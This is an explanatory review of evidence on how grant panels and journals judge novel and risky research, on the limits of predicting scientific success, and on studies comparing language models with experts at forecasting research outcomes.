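If reviewers share a bias against novelty, adding reviewers makes it more harmful. Suppose novel proposals are rare and as good as the others, but each reviewer marks them down by a fifth of the standard deviation of a single reviewer's scores. If single-reviewer reliability is 0.2 and the success rate is 13%, a novel proposal has a 9.2% chance of funding with one reviewer, 7.8% with three and 6.6% with ten. With more reviewers, random errors cancel out and average scores bunch together, so the same deduction drops a proposal below more of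 its competitors.

This deduction hurts novel proposals more when success rates are low. With three reviewers, novel proposals lose about 23% of their awards if the funder backs half of all applications, 40% if it backs 13%, and half if it backs 4%.

### Novelty and risk

A novel project does something nobody has done before, while a risky project has a good chance of failing. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, give examples of how a project can be one without the other. In 1984 the idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers went against decades of medical opinion, but it was fairly easy to test. Marshall and Warren found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis. The teams that raced to make insulin by gene splicing in the late 1970s used a technique that had already worked in earlier experiments, but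 they could still have failed to get the protein right or lost to a rival.

Franzoni and Stephan (2023), as summarised by Azoulay and Greenblatt, distinguish four kinds of risk. The experiments may give disappointing results, the team may be unable to do them, a competitor may publish first, or other scientists may not value the findings.

A panel can be right to turn down risky work. Suppose one project has a 5% chance of being worth 100, another has a 90% chance of being worth 4, and either is worth nothing if it fails. The first is worth 5 on average and the second 3.6. An agency that funds 300 projects like the first can expect about 15 successes, give or take four, so it has little reason to fear individual failures. But if success were worth only 50, the risky project would be worth 2.5 on average, and the panel would be right to prefer the safe one. To show that panels are too cautious,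 a study has to show that the risky projects they reject would have been worth more on average than the safe ones they fund.

### Reviewers assigned at random

Reviewers have to judge new work by what they already know. Boudreau argues that this leaves them with few reliable cues near the frontier of a field. The lack of cues explains why they might disagree about an unusual proposal, but they would mark it down only if they also disliked uncertainty or applied rules of thumb that don't fit the new idea.

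Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested both possibilities in an experiment at a US medical school. They collected 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease and randomly gave 15 of them to each of 142 medical researchers, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 (best) without knowing who had written it. A librarian labelled the proposals with standard medical keywords. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed.

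The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, roughly one standard deviation of all the scores. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth, and among the less novel proposals, those with slightly more novelty scored higher. Evaluators seem to have generally marked the most novel proposals down, since they disagreed no more about them than about the rest.

Researchers can't randomly assign novelty to otherwise identical proposals, so Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for the applicants' records, the subject and the format. They had this information for only 689 of their 2,130 evaluations. At about 14 evaluations per proposal, that covers about 49 proposals, and the most novel fifth is only about ten. Those ten could easily share a fault unrelated to their novelty. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse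 on average.

Random assignment gives much firmer support to their other finding, about the evaluator's own expertise. Evaluators whose publications were closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than the most distant evaluators, whether the proposal was familiar or novel, probably because specialists spot more flaws. A proposal sent to close specialists is therefore at a disadvantage against one sent to generalists. Ranking proposals by the closest experts' scores moved them by 32 places on average, compared with the ranking by all evaluators. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places.

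Real panels may behave differently. Boudreau and colleagues discuss a study by Li in which NIH applicants who cited members of the review committee were more likely to win a grant. Those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together.

### One low score

A critical opinion may also count for more than a favourable one. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in two research competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers and could then change their own.

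Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45, on scales of eight or nine points. Evaluators often responded to low scores by looking for more faults. One who had given a proposal 5 saw scores of 1 to 3, lowered the score to 3 and then explained that the applicants hadn't dealt with a confounding factor.

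Part of this gap comes from the evaluators' starting scores. Someone who has given a very high score can't see a higher one and has plenty of room to lower their own. Among evaluators with middling scores, who could have seen either higher or lower ones, the changes were 0.63 down and 0.56 up, a difference that chance could easily produce. When the study compared the same evaluator's decisions on different proposals, the gap was wider, at 0.91 down and 0.51 up, but the estimates were less precise. The asymmetry is probably real but smaller than the headline figures suggest.

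Lane and colleagues also didn't measure novelty. They call a decision conservative if it favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. Such decisions hurt novel proposals only if those proposals have more visible weaknesses. Sharing opinions doesn't always lower scores either, since most ratings that changed after discussion at ICLR went up. However, ICLR authors can answer criticisms before reviewers revise their ratings, whereas grant applicants usually aren't present for the discussion.

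### Averages and feasibility

Averaging can penalise a proposal that divides reviewers. If 9 is the best score, a proposal with scores of 9, 9 and 3 averages 7.0 and ranks below one with 7, 7 and 8, which averages 7.3. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that averaging makes funding agencies conservative, because novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings.

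The argument that averaging penalises novel proposals assumes that they divide reviewers, but most of the evidence suggests they don't. The medical school experiment found no wider spread in scores for novel proposals, and *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) found none for novel manuscripts in reviews at scientific journals. Risk may be more divisive. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) asked reviewers to score proposals from mock comments in which the risks and weaknesses varied. The risks predicted scores more strongly than the strengths did. Wang reports that the study's 605 experienced reviewers differed more in their scores when the comments described higher risk. Averaging may therefore hurt risky proposals without much affecting novel ones.

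Evaluators also tend to emphasise feasibility. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite two studies that found this, one of a NASA robotics contest and one by Krieger and Nanda (2022) of how a global drug company divided money among its research projects. Feasibility is a sensible criterion, but it often depends on who has had funding before. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two projects on AI news systems. One covers English, for which data and preliminary results already exist, and the other covers a language with few speakers and might spend its first year collecting data. If the panel always picks the project that is ready to start, the smaller language "stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before".

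### Renewals at the NIH

The largest test on real grant decisions is Azoulay and Greenblatt's study of 103,164 NIH grant periods that began between 1980 and 2015. They checked whether NIH renewed each grant, which it did 45% of the time. They had no access to the proposals, so they measured risk in four ways from the papers each grant had already produced. They adjusted for the investigator's record, the institution, the panel and the year.

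| Sign of risk | How the study measured it | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Gap in citation rank between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Disruption | How far later papers cite the grant's most disruptive paper without citing its sources | 11.1 points lower |
| Changing direction | Share of keyword pairs new to the investigator's work of the past five years | 6.9 points lower |
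| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs that no other grant from the same panel and year used | 4.0 points lower |

The NIH was more likely to renew grants whose papers used keyword combinations that had entered the literature in the previous three years. This bonus for novelty was about as large as the penalty for risk, and it is the clearest evidence that grant panels can favour novelty.

The penalty for risk appears on four quite different measures, but each result also has a possible explanation other than reviewers' aversion to risk. A wide gap between a grant's best and worst papers means that at least one paper did badly, so a panel may have been reacting to weak work. An investigator who changes direction may prefer to apply for a new grant instead of renewing the old one, which would appear in the data as a failure to renew. Azoulay and Greenblatt think most investigators did apply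 for renewal, because 35.9% of the grants in their data won renewal in 2015, close to the NIH's 34.5% success rate for renewal applications. That comparison covers investigators in general, so it is weaker evidence about those who changed direction. They also found about the same penalty when the original proposal had already announced the change, so some grants fared worse even though reviewers had approved the new direction.

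The study also starts with projects that had already won funding once. If the first panel turned away the riskiest proposals, the true penalty is larger than these figures. Stephan and Franzoni say in an essay for Brookings (2023) that the whole field has this problem, because outside researchers can't see unfunded proposals. In another essay for Brookings (2023), Azoulay proposes using the NIH's internal records to test for the penalty at the first application, and running randomised trials of changes to review.

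Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think the penalty is too large. First, it was generally larger for investigators on their first major grant and, for the two keyword measures, in more novel areas. In both cases panels know less about what the work might be worth, so finding out is more valuable. Second, riskier grants did better once renewed, with more citations from patents. If panels hold risky grants to a higher standard, the ones they renew should turn out better. But risky grants also vary more, so a few big successes could raise their average even if panels held every grant to the same standard. For extreme outcomes, the result also reversed after an adjustment for how productive the first grant had been.

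None of these studies can count the ideas that scientists never submit. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a private funding programme, in which 78% said they would change their research a good deal if funding agencies' demands didn't constrain them, and many would choose more ambitious work. The NIH has programmes for high-risk research, but it made only 106 awards through them in 2021, equal to 1.4% of the number of standard project grants and their equivalents.

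### Why journals may be more welcoming

Teplitskiy and colleagues found no penalty for novelty among 27,323 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals. They counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that authors seldom cite together. The acceptance rate averaged 32%, and was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of manuscripts than for the least novel fifth.

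Most of this preference for novel papers came from editors. Reviewers' recommendations had little connection with novelty. At *Cell*, among papers that reviewers liked equally well, editors accepted the most novel 18 percentage points more often than the least novel. Papers that combined novel and conventional elements generally did best. Across the journals, papers whose reference lists were the most conventional overall were accepted 19.9 percentage points more often than those whose lists were the least conventional, although the difference at *Cell* leaned the other way.

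Missing papers could have produced some of the apparent preference for novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues could usually measure a rejected paper's novelty only if they found it in another journal, and they couldn't find 46% of the papers *Cell* had rejected. Suppose a journal accepts 20 of 100 novel papers and 20 of 100 ordinary ones. If 40 of the rejected novel papers and 60 of the rejected ordinary ones later appear elsewhere, the acceptance rate will look like 33% for novel papers and 25% for ordinary ones. Such a gap is plausible if novel papers are harder to publish. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) reports that journals took longer to handle the more novel papers among about 700,000 publications.

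Even so, the contrast with grants may be real. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers reject surprising proposals but welcome surprising papers. For example, reviewers might give a surprising hypothesis a 10% chance of being true and a familiar one 85%, so funding a test of the surprising one looks like a probable waste of money. If both studies then produce equally strong supporting evidence, the surprising hypothesis might rise to 70% and the familiar one to 99%, so readers learn far more from the surprising paper. A grant applicant doesn't yet have results that could change reviewers' minds. If the model is right, a panel can penalise novelty without being prejudiced against it, and telling reviewers to be more open-minded won't achieve much.

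### Late citations

The harm done by rejecting novel work depends on how valuable that work would have been. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined the value of novel work using 1,056,936 articles published in 2001. They called a paper novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs that were harder to combine. Novel papers had a higher potential for major impact, but their impact was also less certain.

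Novel papers took longer to be recognised. In the first few years after publication, they were less likely to be among the most cited, and they tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor (average citations per article) than expected. A funder that judges its panels by early citations or journal prestige could therefore conclude that its boldest choices were mistakes. The panels would learn to avoid such choices, and the funder would not see the error in later data, because the missed discoveries would never appear there. According to research that Boudreau and colleagues cite, between a third and a half of rejected applicants abandon the line of research.

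These results come from published papers, so they can't show how rejected proposals would have done. If novel papers had to be better than others to be published, their later success would partly reflect that selection.

### How much depends on the measure

The studies that disagree about novelty also define it differently. In the medical school experiment, a keyword pair was new only if nobody had published on it before. For the NIH renewals, it still counted as new if other scientists had introduced it up to three years earlier. The second measure therefore includes topics that have just become fashionable, which panels could easily reward while punishing combinations that nobody has tried. Azoulay and Greenblatt similarly suggest that funders may favour "safe" forms of novelty. That explanation is also consistent with the experiment's finding that a little novelty raised scores but a lot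 lowered them.

The two measures based on reference lists don't agree either, and evidently capture different things. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan looked for pairs of journals that had never been cited together before, and found that novel papers were slow to gain citations. In the journal data, where novelty meant an unusual pair of journals, the most novel papers had roughly 28% more citations after one year than the least novel. Among papers with five years of citations, novelty was associated with slightly fewer, though that result depended on which other factors the analysis took into account.

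All these measures can also miss what scientists mean by originality. A proposal that would overturn a theory may use the same keywords and cite the same journals as one that assumes the theory is true. An incoherent proposal can score as highly novel because nobody has had a reason to combine its topics. If reviewers mark down incoherent proposals, their scores will appear biased against novelty on a keyword measure.

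The evidence that grant panels penalise novelty in general is therefore weak. It rests heavily on about ten proposals in one experiment, and the much larger NIH study suggests the opposite. The evidence that they penalise risk is stronger, since four measures agree and the experiments on low scores and described risks suggest how this could happen. However, no study has measured the risk of proposals before the decision and then followed both those funded and those rejected.

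## Why some success cannot be foreseen

A promising project may fail because the panel overlooked a flaw in the proposal, or because the outcome depended on something nobody could have known at the time. Better judges could prevent only the oversights, so a funder thinking of paying for more careful review needs to know how common they are.

Imagine an ideal forecaster who makes the best possible use of everything anyone knew on the day of the decision. Let A be the correlation between the ideal forecasts and the outcomes, and q the correlation between a panel's scores and the ideal forecasts. The panel's predictive validity is then

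r = q × A

This holds because the ideal forecast's errors are unrelated to anything known beforehand, including the panel's scores. The scores can therefore predict outcomes only to the extent that they correlate with the ideal forecast.

A panel's validity is the product of A, the validity that perfect reviewing would achieve, and q, the fraction of A that the reviewers achieve. Suppose a panel's validity is 0.2. If q is 0.25 and A is 0.8, the reviewers are missing most of what they could foresee, and perfect reviewing would raise validity to 0.8. If q is 0.8 and A is 0.25, perfect reviewing would raise it only to 0.25. Random disagreement among reviewers lowers q, so averaging the scores of more reviewers can raise q, but it cannot raise A.

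### Popper's argument

The best-known argument that some success is unforeseeable comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found laws of history and to predict what comes next. A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out the argument from his preface:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
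2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for such predictions.
5. Historicism, Popper's name for the search for such a theory, therefore fails.

Only the second step of Popper's argument matters to a funder. He defended it by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known what the internet would be and how it would work, the internet would already have been known in 1957. *The Hard Problem of Future of Science* gives a similar example: anyone predicting general relativity in enough detail in 1901 would already have needed to know its equations.

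Popper accepted that this argument fell short of a logical proof, and he later published a more formal one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, and therefore that no society can predict its own future knowledge.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any such knowledge. The objection is logically sound but makes little difference to a funder, because the history of science gives plenty of reason to expect surprises, as the article accepts.

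People can sometimes foresee a discovery in part, which is a bigger problem for applying the argument to research. The same article mentions people who predicted television early in the twentieth century without knowing how to build one. Adams and Le Verrier went further in the nineteenth century, when they used Newton's mechanics and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, Neptune, which astronomers then found. These forecasters already had the concepts they needed. Popper's argument is strongest for discoveries that require a new concept, since describing the concept in advance would amount to inventing it.

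Popper thought his argument still allowed scientists to make conditional predictions, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold, and to test economic theories with them.

### Ranking proposals without knowing their results

A panel can judge whether a project is a good bet without knowing what it will discover. A University of Turku blog post, *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom*, gives the example of fusion power. Funders pay for expensive fusion experiments without knowing whether fusion will ever be commercially useful, because they expect the experiments to help answer that question.

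Suppose half of all proposals have a 5% chance of an important discovery and the other half have a 20% chance. A judge can tell which half each proposal belongs to, and nobody can know anything more. If the judge funds only the better half, 20% of the grants will succeed, compared with 12.5% under random selection. That is 60% more discoveries for the same number of grants. Yet four out of five grants will fail, and across all the proposals the judge's forecasts will have a correlation of only 0.23 with success and an AUC of 0.67. No judge could do better, though these figures might look mediocre in a study of peer review.

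The argument does have some force against ranking projects that might overturn the theories reviewers use to judge them. The Turku post discusses the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's claim that people can tell only afterwards which research was worth pursuing, because the research may change the standards for judging it. Galileo's programme conflicted with much of what his contemporaries accepted, so a panel of them could have given it a low chance of success for reasons that seemed good. But few grant proposals are this radical. If a project tests a new use of an existing drug, reviewers' standards are unlikely to change before the results arrive.

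### What carrying out a plan reveals

A plan can look good on paper because reviewers have to imagine the results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well ratings of ideas hold up after researchers carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea in their chosen area of language-processing research. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, which kept the projects small.

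The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, with four or five reviewers per paper, without knowing where the ideas had come from. Other reviewers had rated the ideas on the same 1-to-10 scales before anyone carried them out.

| Rating | AI ideas, before and after | Human ideas, before and after | Correlation, AI ideas | Correlation, human ideas |
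|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The early ratings barely predicted which ideas would turn out best. But with so few projects, the true correlation for the overall rating of human ideas could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Reviewer noise also lowers the measured correlation. If the average ratings had a reliability of 0.5 both times, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.25.

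The comments show more clearly what reviewers had missed. Before the work was done, many assumed that the method would succeed. One wrote that a proposal was "pretty hard to predict" and would make a solid paper if the experiments went well. Afterwards, nearly all considered the results, and many noticed weak comparisons with existing methods, missing analyses or high computing costs.

A more careful reader could have caught some of these problems in advance. One AI-generated plan relied on a dataset that didn't exist, which anyone could have checked. It is harder to predict whether a new prompting method will beat a simple one. The study doesn't show how much of the error was avoidable, but it shows one mistake that reviewers could correct. They rated the AI ideas higher than the human ones beforehand, but the AI ideas' overall scores then fell by 2.0 points, compared with 0.6 for the human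 ideas. Reviewers who knew this could have marked AI ideas down, although the right correction might differ for ideas from newer models.

### How an audience responds

Even a finished product can succeed or fail partly by chance. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors chose without seeing other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world offered the same songs and started with no downloads.

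The same songs did not win in every world, as they should have if quality alone determined success. The songs that independent visitors judged best rarely did badly and those they judged worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. "Lockdown" by the band 52metro ranked 26th among the independent visitors, first in one world and 40th in another. Seeing other people's choices also increased the winners' lead. That lead and the differences between worlds both grew in a second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of popularity.

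A few early downloads could attract more listeners, whose downloads would attract still more. A forecaster who knew everything about the songs would still need to know who would visit each world first and what they would choose. Popper used a related idea in arguing against determinism. *The Open Universe*, a review in the London Review of Books of Popper's book of that name, explains that a vanishingly small difference in starting conditions can lead to an indefinitely large difference in results.

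Researchers can also use the separate worlds to measure the limit on forecasting, because the square-root ceiling for disagreeing panels applies to outcomes too. If the correlation between a song's success in one world and its success in another is C, a forecast based on the song alone can have a correlation of at most √C with its success in a single world.

Something similar happens to scientific papers when researchers find them through citation counts or read what their colleagues are reading. The parallel is loose, because scientists can test a paper's claims, unlike listeners, who can only go by taste. This kind of luck also affects popularity more than value, which is another reason not to judge a panel by citations alone.

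### When a scientist's best paper comes

Funders often use an applicant's career so far to predict their future work. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) examined the careers of 2,887 physicists and of scientists in other fields. It found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Scientists tend to publish their most cited paper fairly early in their careers because they publish more papers then.

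If a physicist writes 50 papers, the chance that the best one is among the last five is 10%, the same as for the first five. These data give little support for favouring either young or senior scientists in the expectation that their best paper will come at that stage, except that people who publish more have more chances.

However, scientists differed from one another in a stable way. In Sinatra and colleagues' fitted model, a paper's citations after ten years equal Q × p. Each scientist has a Q that stays roughly constant throughout their career, while p is drawn at random for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. A scientist with twice the Q of another gets twice the citations from an equally lucky paper.

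This makes a scientist's average success easier to predict than the success of a single paper. If Q accounts for a fifth of the variation in the logarithm of citations, someone who knew every scientist's Q exactly could predict the log citations of a single paper with a correlation of about 0.45. For the average of ten papers by the same scientist, the correlation would be about 0.85, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. A funder who wants predictable results therefore has reason to fund people for long periods, but Q partly reflects advantages such as a good laboratory or a famous name.

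Some of what the model treats as luck may be foreseeable. It includes everything that makes one of a scientist's papers more cited than another, including differences in the ideas, which a reviewer might notice when reading the proposals. Timing isn't entirely random either. In *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that a scientist's most successful papers tend to come close together, although the streak can start at any point. A recent hit may therefore be a somewhat better sign of future success than an old one.

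### Genetic evidence for new drugs

Advance information helps a great deal in drug development. Only about 10% of drug programmes that reach human trials end in approval. Most drugs act on a particular protein, called their target. If people born with a variant in the gene for that protein are more or less likely to get a disease, this is rough evidence of how a drug that changes the protein would affect the disease.

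Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched 29,476 pairs of drug targets and diseases with databases of genetic findings. A drug programme whose target had genetic support for the same or a very similar disease was 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to the market as one without it. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene. It was lower, though still above 2, when the evidence came from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people and often leave doubt about which gene is responsible. The ratio was higher when researchers were more confident that they had identified the right gene.

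The advantage was greatest in the later trials, which test whether a drug works. This is to be expected if the genetic evidence is informative about the cause of the disease.

Genetic support is still a poor predictor by the usual measures, because only 6.9% of the pairs that had reached human trials had it. If the overall approval rate is 10%, a ratio of 2.6 means that about 23% of supported programmes succeed, compared with 9% of the others. Across all programmes, that gives a correlation of only 0.12 and an AUC of 0.55, about the same as for NIH scores among funded grants. A company that can choose supported targets nevertheless more than doubles its success rate. But more than three quarters of those programmes still fail, even with some of the best advance evidence in the field.

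Researchers found most of the genetic support behind these figures only after the drug programmes had begun, so companies couldn't have used it to choose their targets. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* concludes from earlier studies that the benefit for future programmes remains unclear. However, King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that the evidence did predict later successes for single-gene diseases. A newer analysis, *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, puts the advantage from genome-wide studies at 2.76 times and finds it stable over time, so the original figure is less likely to have been a fluke of the early data.

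The 2.6 figure also applies only to targets that companies had already judged worth testing. Most genetic findings don't lead to a drug. For type 2 diabetes, 4 of the 19 genes known from single-gene forms of the disease were targets of marketed drugs. Of the 862 genes from genome-wide studies, only 3 were targets of marketed drugs and lacked such single-gene evidence.

Companies seem to have made little use of this information. Only 4.8% of the pairs in active trials had genetic support, about the same share as among abandoned pairs. Some of this limited use is probably avoidable error, but much of the evidence is recent. Minikel and colleagues cite an average delay of 13 years between a genetic discovery and the first trial based on it.

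Genetic research raises A in the formula by adding to what anyone can know before a trial. Better judges working from the old evidence could have raised only q. A pilot experiment can also raise A for a grant proposal, as a small first investment does for a start-up.

### Finding where the limit lies

To show that some success can't be foreseen, rather than that judges are poor at foreseeing it, researchers would need an upper bound on how well anyone could predict results from the ideas alone. A funder could estimate this bound by giving the same idea to two teams that work separately and comparing their results, a method similar to the music experiment's test of songs. If the two teams' results correlate at 0.3 across many ideas, nobody who sees only the ideas can predict a single team's result with a correlation above √0.3, or about 0.55. Si and colleagues had only one researcher carry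 out each idea, so they couldn't separate the quality of the idea from the luck or skill of the researcher.

With 100 ideas and two teams for each, a measured correlation of 0.3 would have an uncertainty range of about 0.1 to 0.5, which would put the ceiling between 0.33 and 0.68. At 100 hours per project, this would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years for one person. That is feasible for small computing projects, but would cost far more for research like the typical NIH grant.

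The true limit on prediction could still be well below that ceiling, because repeating a project shows only the luck in how people carry it out. If a drug targets the wrong protein, both teams will fail, and their matching results will make the failure look predictable even if nobody could have known about the protein when the panel met.

A forecast that beats a panel using only information available at the time gives a lower bound on A, because at least that much of the panel's error was avoidable. Lyonnet and Stern's algorithm outperformed French venture investors in this way, and language models that outperform experts would be similar evidence. A failed attempt, such as the one with the Nigerian business plans, is less informative because a method with more data or better questions might succeed.

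Researchers can take all the projects that the best available forecaster gave the same chance of success, say 20%, and search for any fact recorded beforehand that separates the successes from the failures. If such a fact keeps separating them in new cases, the forecaster missed something. If people with different methods and plenty of data keep finding no such fact, it becomes more likely that 20% was the best estimate anyone could have made.

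Grant panels' judgments have a correlation of roughly 0.2 with outcomes across all applications. Without a measure of the highest correlation any forecast could reach, nobody can tell whether panels have achieved most of what is possible or less than half. If repeating projects showed that the limit was 0.55, and the best forecasts already reached 0.5, a funder would gain little by looking for better judges.

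## Whether language models predict research outcomes better than experts

If a language model predicts results better than experts who have the same information, then some of the experts' error was avoidable. Lyonnet and Stern's algorithm showed this for venture investors. Researchers have tested language models on research ideas, experiments and grant applications. Some tests compare the models' predictions with measured results, while others use citations, journals' decisions or experts' opinions. A model can score well on the second kind just by learning what experts already like.

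In many of the tests, a judge must choose the better of two ideas, so guessing is right half the time. For comparison, grant panels' scores correlate with outcomes at roughly 0.2 across all applications. If scores and outcomes follow bell curves, a panel with a correlation of 0.2 would pick the better of two random proposals about 56% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be right about 67% of the time.

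### Measured results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of AI methods with the same goal, such as helping a language model answer questions about long documents. Each pair came with a description of both methods and a list of benchmarks, the field's standard performance tests. The task was to predict which method had performed better on more of the benchmarks.

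Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs about language processing. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five was right 48.9% of the time, while Wen and colleagues' system was right 64.4% of the time. The system combined a search tool for older papers with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs. It was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 test pairs, but no experts attempted the full set.

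The comparison with experts is uncertain because there were so few pairs. The experts got 22 right and the system 29, and if the two sets of answers were unrelated, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The best researcher on each topic did nearly as well as the system, at 60.0%, although Wen and colleagues picked these people by their scores on the same pairs. Each expert sided with the majority of their group of five 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

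The full set gives firmer evidence that the results were partly predictable. At least one method in every pair came out after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool retrieved only papers from before that date. Researchers tend to publish methods that beat older ones, but the system was not simply backing the newer method, since it was about as accurate when the older one had won. It was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for another study. Without the special training, GPT-4.1 was right only about half the time. It improved by learning from thousands of past results, practice that reviewers almost never get.

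More recent models can do a narrower version of this task without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on predicting how 269 changes to machine learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, and its predictions correlated with the results at 0.70.

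That correlation is far higher than any found for grant panels, but the task was easier in two ways. The models saw the exact code for each change, whereas a grant reviewer sees only a plan. Bansal and colleagues also had models write half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that outcomes would vary in both directions. This is the opposite of range restriction, and it makes the correlation higher than it would be among ideas that people seriously hoped would work. All five models also underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted about 1.2. The study didn't test any people, so it can't show whether experts would have done worse.

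Language models also predict results better when given lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which drew on more than 2,600 experimental records from nine research settings, found that these lessons raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. Adding them could improve predictions more than switching to another model.

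In the natural sciences, models have not clearly outperformed experts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology whose results all appeared after March 2025, too late to be in the models' training data. Fifteen models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and experts in the relevant subfields about 20%. Scores were low partly because most questions required a number or an explanation rather than a choice from a list. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

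The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. Both rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The experts' overall accuracy was 20%, so they can have put at most a quarter of the questions in the most predictable group, which implies that they considered most of the results hard to foresee.

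The models also did better on the questions that the experts had rated as predictable. This suggests that the ratings reflected how predictable the experiments were as well as the limits of the experts' knowledge. A funder could ask reviewers for such ratings and pay for a pilot experiment when they think the result can't be predicted.

### Citations and journals

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify which of two papers had more citations, using only titles, abstracts and dates. Each pair came from the same field and period. The best trained model was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task. The trained model was about as accurate on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training examples.

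These percentages are hard to compare with a grant panel's much lower 56%, because Tong and colleagues used pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other, and because an abstract usually reports what the researchers found. They also give no figure for human judges on the same pairs. To check whether the models were relying on famous names or institutions, they compared papers linked to the same faculty member, and the gains from training persisted.

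In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tried to approximate the stage at which a researcher has only an idea. They reduced recent articles to short "pitches" containing the research question and the theory behind it, without the methods, results or authors. Language models then had to identify which of four tiers of journal had published each article. In management research, 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers took the same test.

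| Judge | Pitches placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| General-purpose models, average of eleven | 31.1% |
| Editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Model trained on articles from 2015–2020 | 46.7% |
| Best model trained on recent articles | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties. The winning model was a small one that cost very little to train.

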